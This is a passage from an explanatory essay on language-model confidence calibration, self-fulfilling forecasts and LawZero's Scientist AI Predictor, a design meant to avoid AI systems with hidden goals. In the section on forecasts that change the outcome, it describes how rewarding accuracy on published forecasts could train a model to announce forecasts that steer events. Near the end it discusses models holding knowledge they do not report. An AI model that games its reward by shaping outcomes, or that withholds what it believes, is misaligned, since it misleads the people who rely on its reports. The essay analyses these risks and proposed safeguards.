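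Two small studies differ on how good a substitute consistency is. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to two models without any special training and corrected for errors in the benchmark. Stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 95% of the time, while agreement with three further answers did so less than 80% of the time. All three further answers agreed with four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, so stated confidence in this study seems to have held information that agreement lacked. On 50 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that consistency correlated with correctness at 0.31 and stated confidence at 0.21, a difference well within the margin of error.

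Yax and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions that models answered without written reasoning, so larger models that reason first may learn more. But their finding suggests that the improved calibration Chandak and colleagues found outside forecasting may come only from models learning to report their own consistency. A model that learns this will be better calibrated on many subjects but still confident about any misconception it repeats every time.

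### Forecasts that change the outcome

The argument for honest reports assumes that $p$ stays the same whatever the model reports. This holds for a coin, and for old questions whose forecasts nobody saw. It can fail for a published forecast. Suppose depositors read a model's forecast that a bank will fail, and the chance of failure is $0.1+0.8q$ when the model announces $q$:

| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance of failure | Expected squared error |
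|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only accurate announcement, 50%, has the worst expected score. In the earlier formula, the report couldn't affect $p(1-p)$. Here it does, so the reward favours announcements that make the outcome more predictable. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who has to predict the result. He can make his prediction accurate by forecasting a defeat and playing badly.

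Training can produce this effect without anyone intending it. If developers publish a model's forecasts, wait for the outcomes and reward the model for accuracy, reinforcement learning will strengthen whichever forecasts scored well.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by training only on a fixed set of past records. The model that made a forecast can't be rewarded for what happens after the forecast is released, and developers may not use those results to choose between saved versions of the model. They may add the results to a later model's data as ordinary observations.

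The model could still predict the effects of its own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an action with consequences, and ask for a number that the model would still predict after accounting for those consequences. For the bank, that number is 50%. Other cases have several such numbers or none. In one of their examples, a point moves left or right at random, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast whenever that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range makes itself true, so accuracy can't determine which to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can inspect.

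An accurate forecast may also be harmful. If the bank would fail 10% of the time without any announcement, publishing an accurate forecast of 50% raises the odds of failure ninefold. The design therefore includes a guardrail that withholds a forecast if releasing it would raise the odds of a listed harm by too much.

### Scientist AI

Developers can't check most claims by waiting for an outcome. Nobody can go back to see who founded a medieval town, and testing every medical claim in a trial would take too long. Scientist AI is meant to estimate from text how likely such claims are to be true. Its main purpose is to avoid AI systems with hidden goals, and it comes from LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the Predictor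 returns 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

The first step, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization, is to rewrite the training data. A sentence from a web page becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. Their example is "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025: The Earth is constantly accelerating upward". This record is true even though the claim in it is false. Only direct measurements, computation results and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

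Next, the system adds the claim itself as a latent variable. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for a record. When the record is that source S asserted X, these statements must include "X is true". The Explainer might also propose that S copied an older source or has something to sell. The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well the statements explain the records. So "Canberra is the capital of Australia" gets its own probability, even if no record states it as a plain fact.

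Finally, the Predictor estimates the probability of X given all the evidence. Its training objective must have only one minimum, the Bayesian posterior, which is a prior updated by Bayes' rule on every record. The best next-token prediction averages over possible states of the world and possible writers, whereas the Predictor is supposed to report only how likely the states of the world are. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could also recover next-token probabilities, since it can assign a probability to the statement that a text continues in a certain way.

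### Three writers

For example, suppose X has an even chance of being true, and three writers assert it. Each is right 80% of the time and reached their view independently. Each assertion is four times as likely if X is true as if it is false, so the odds of X are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, and its probability is 64/65, or 98.5%.

If all three copied one source that is right 80% of the time, their three assertions amount to one. The odds are then 4 to 1 and the probability is 80%. A Predictor that doesn't know which is the case has to consider both. Suppose copying has an even chance beforehand. Independent writers of this kind all agree only 52% of the time, while copyists always agree, so agreement itself raises the chance of copying to 66%. The probability of X is then

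$$0.34\times 98.5\%+0.66\times 80\%\approx 86\%.$$

Writers' reliability matters even more. If writers are right only 40% of the time on a question, as they might be about a common misconception, three independent assertions of X should lower its probability to 23%. A Predictor that used a reliability of 80% would output 98.5%.

Claims alone also cannot show how reliable the writers are. The pattern of claims is the same if X is true and writers are right 80% of the time as it is if X is false and they are right 20% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires a prior or verified facts that show how often these writers are right. Scientist AI therefore uses explicit assumptions about its sources, whereas a next-token predictor can match the text without any.

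### Objections and replies

Directly verified facts are rare outside mathematics and the formal sciences, so a Predictor might never learn what "X is true" means for history or gossip. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting any recorded assertion involves the probability that its claim is true, so the Predictor is trained to estimate such probabilities on every subject. They add that measurements and proofs will anchor the meaning of "true", and that the Predictor isn't bound by the scientific consensus, because it treats published theories as hypotheses.

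That reply depends on facts explaining text better than opinions do. Bengio and colleagues argue that states of the world usually cause people's beliefs, and that one fact can explain what thousands of people wrote in different places and languages. This argument is persuasive for Canberra but weaker for misconceptions, because "people believe X" also explains thousands of texts at once. In Krestnikov's experiments, correct solutions generally had no advantage when the false ones followed a single consistent rule. His networks only predicted tokens, though, and had no separate variable for truth.

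Bengio and colleagues assume that the distinction between facts and assertions will carry over to informal subjects, but they say this premise needs testing. They support it by noting that language builds new sentences from familiar parts. To test it, they suggest checking whether a Predictor treats "X" and "someone said X" differently, and whether its answers stay consistent under paraphrase, translation and negation. Their guarantees of accuracy apply only in the limit of enough data and computation, and they concern the Bayesian posterior, which can be wrong if the data or the prior are poor.

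There is no complete algorithm for sorting the sources either. The paper lists requirements that a sorting method must meet and recommends treating a record as an assertion when in doubt. According to the paper, mistakes should be rare and can be handled with quality checks and greater uncertainty. But some mistakes would be serious, because the Predictor treats anything recorded as a plain fact as true. If the sorting software filed "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as a fact, the Predictor would accept it no matter how many atlases contradicted it.

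It is also not always clear which statements should count as factual. LawZero's examples include the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 and the link between smoking and lung cancer. Someone measured the temperature, but it reaches the dataset because a weather service published it, and the link with cancer is a conclusion from many studies. Deciding which publishers count as measuring instruments is much like writing an answer key.

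The last objection is that a model may hold information it doesn't report, which is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Explainer must put its reasons into ordinary sentences, and that the Predictor's probabilities for those sentences determine the result. A pleasant-sounding reason that didn't support the conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. They accept that this is a partial solution, since the network could contain beliefs that it never puts into sentences.

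No one appears to have published a test of a trained Predictor since the paper came out in July 2026. LawZero's research page listed none in late November, and that month Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Bengio and colleagues note that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data would be a way to test the idea sooner, though they don't intend to build the Predictor from one.
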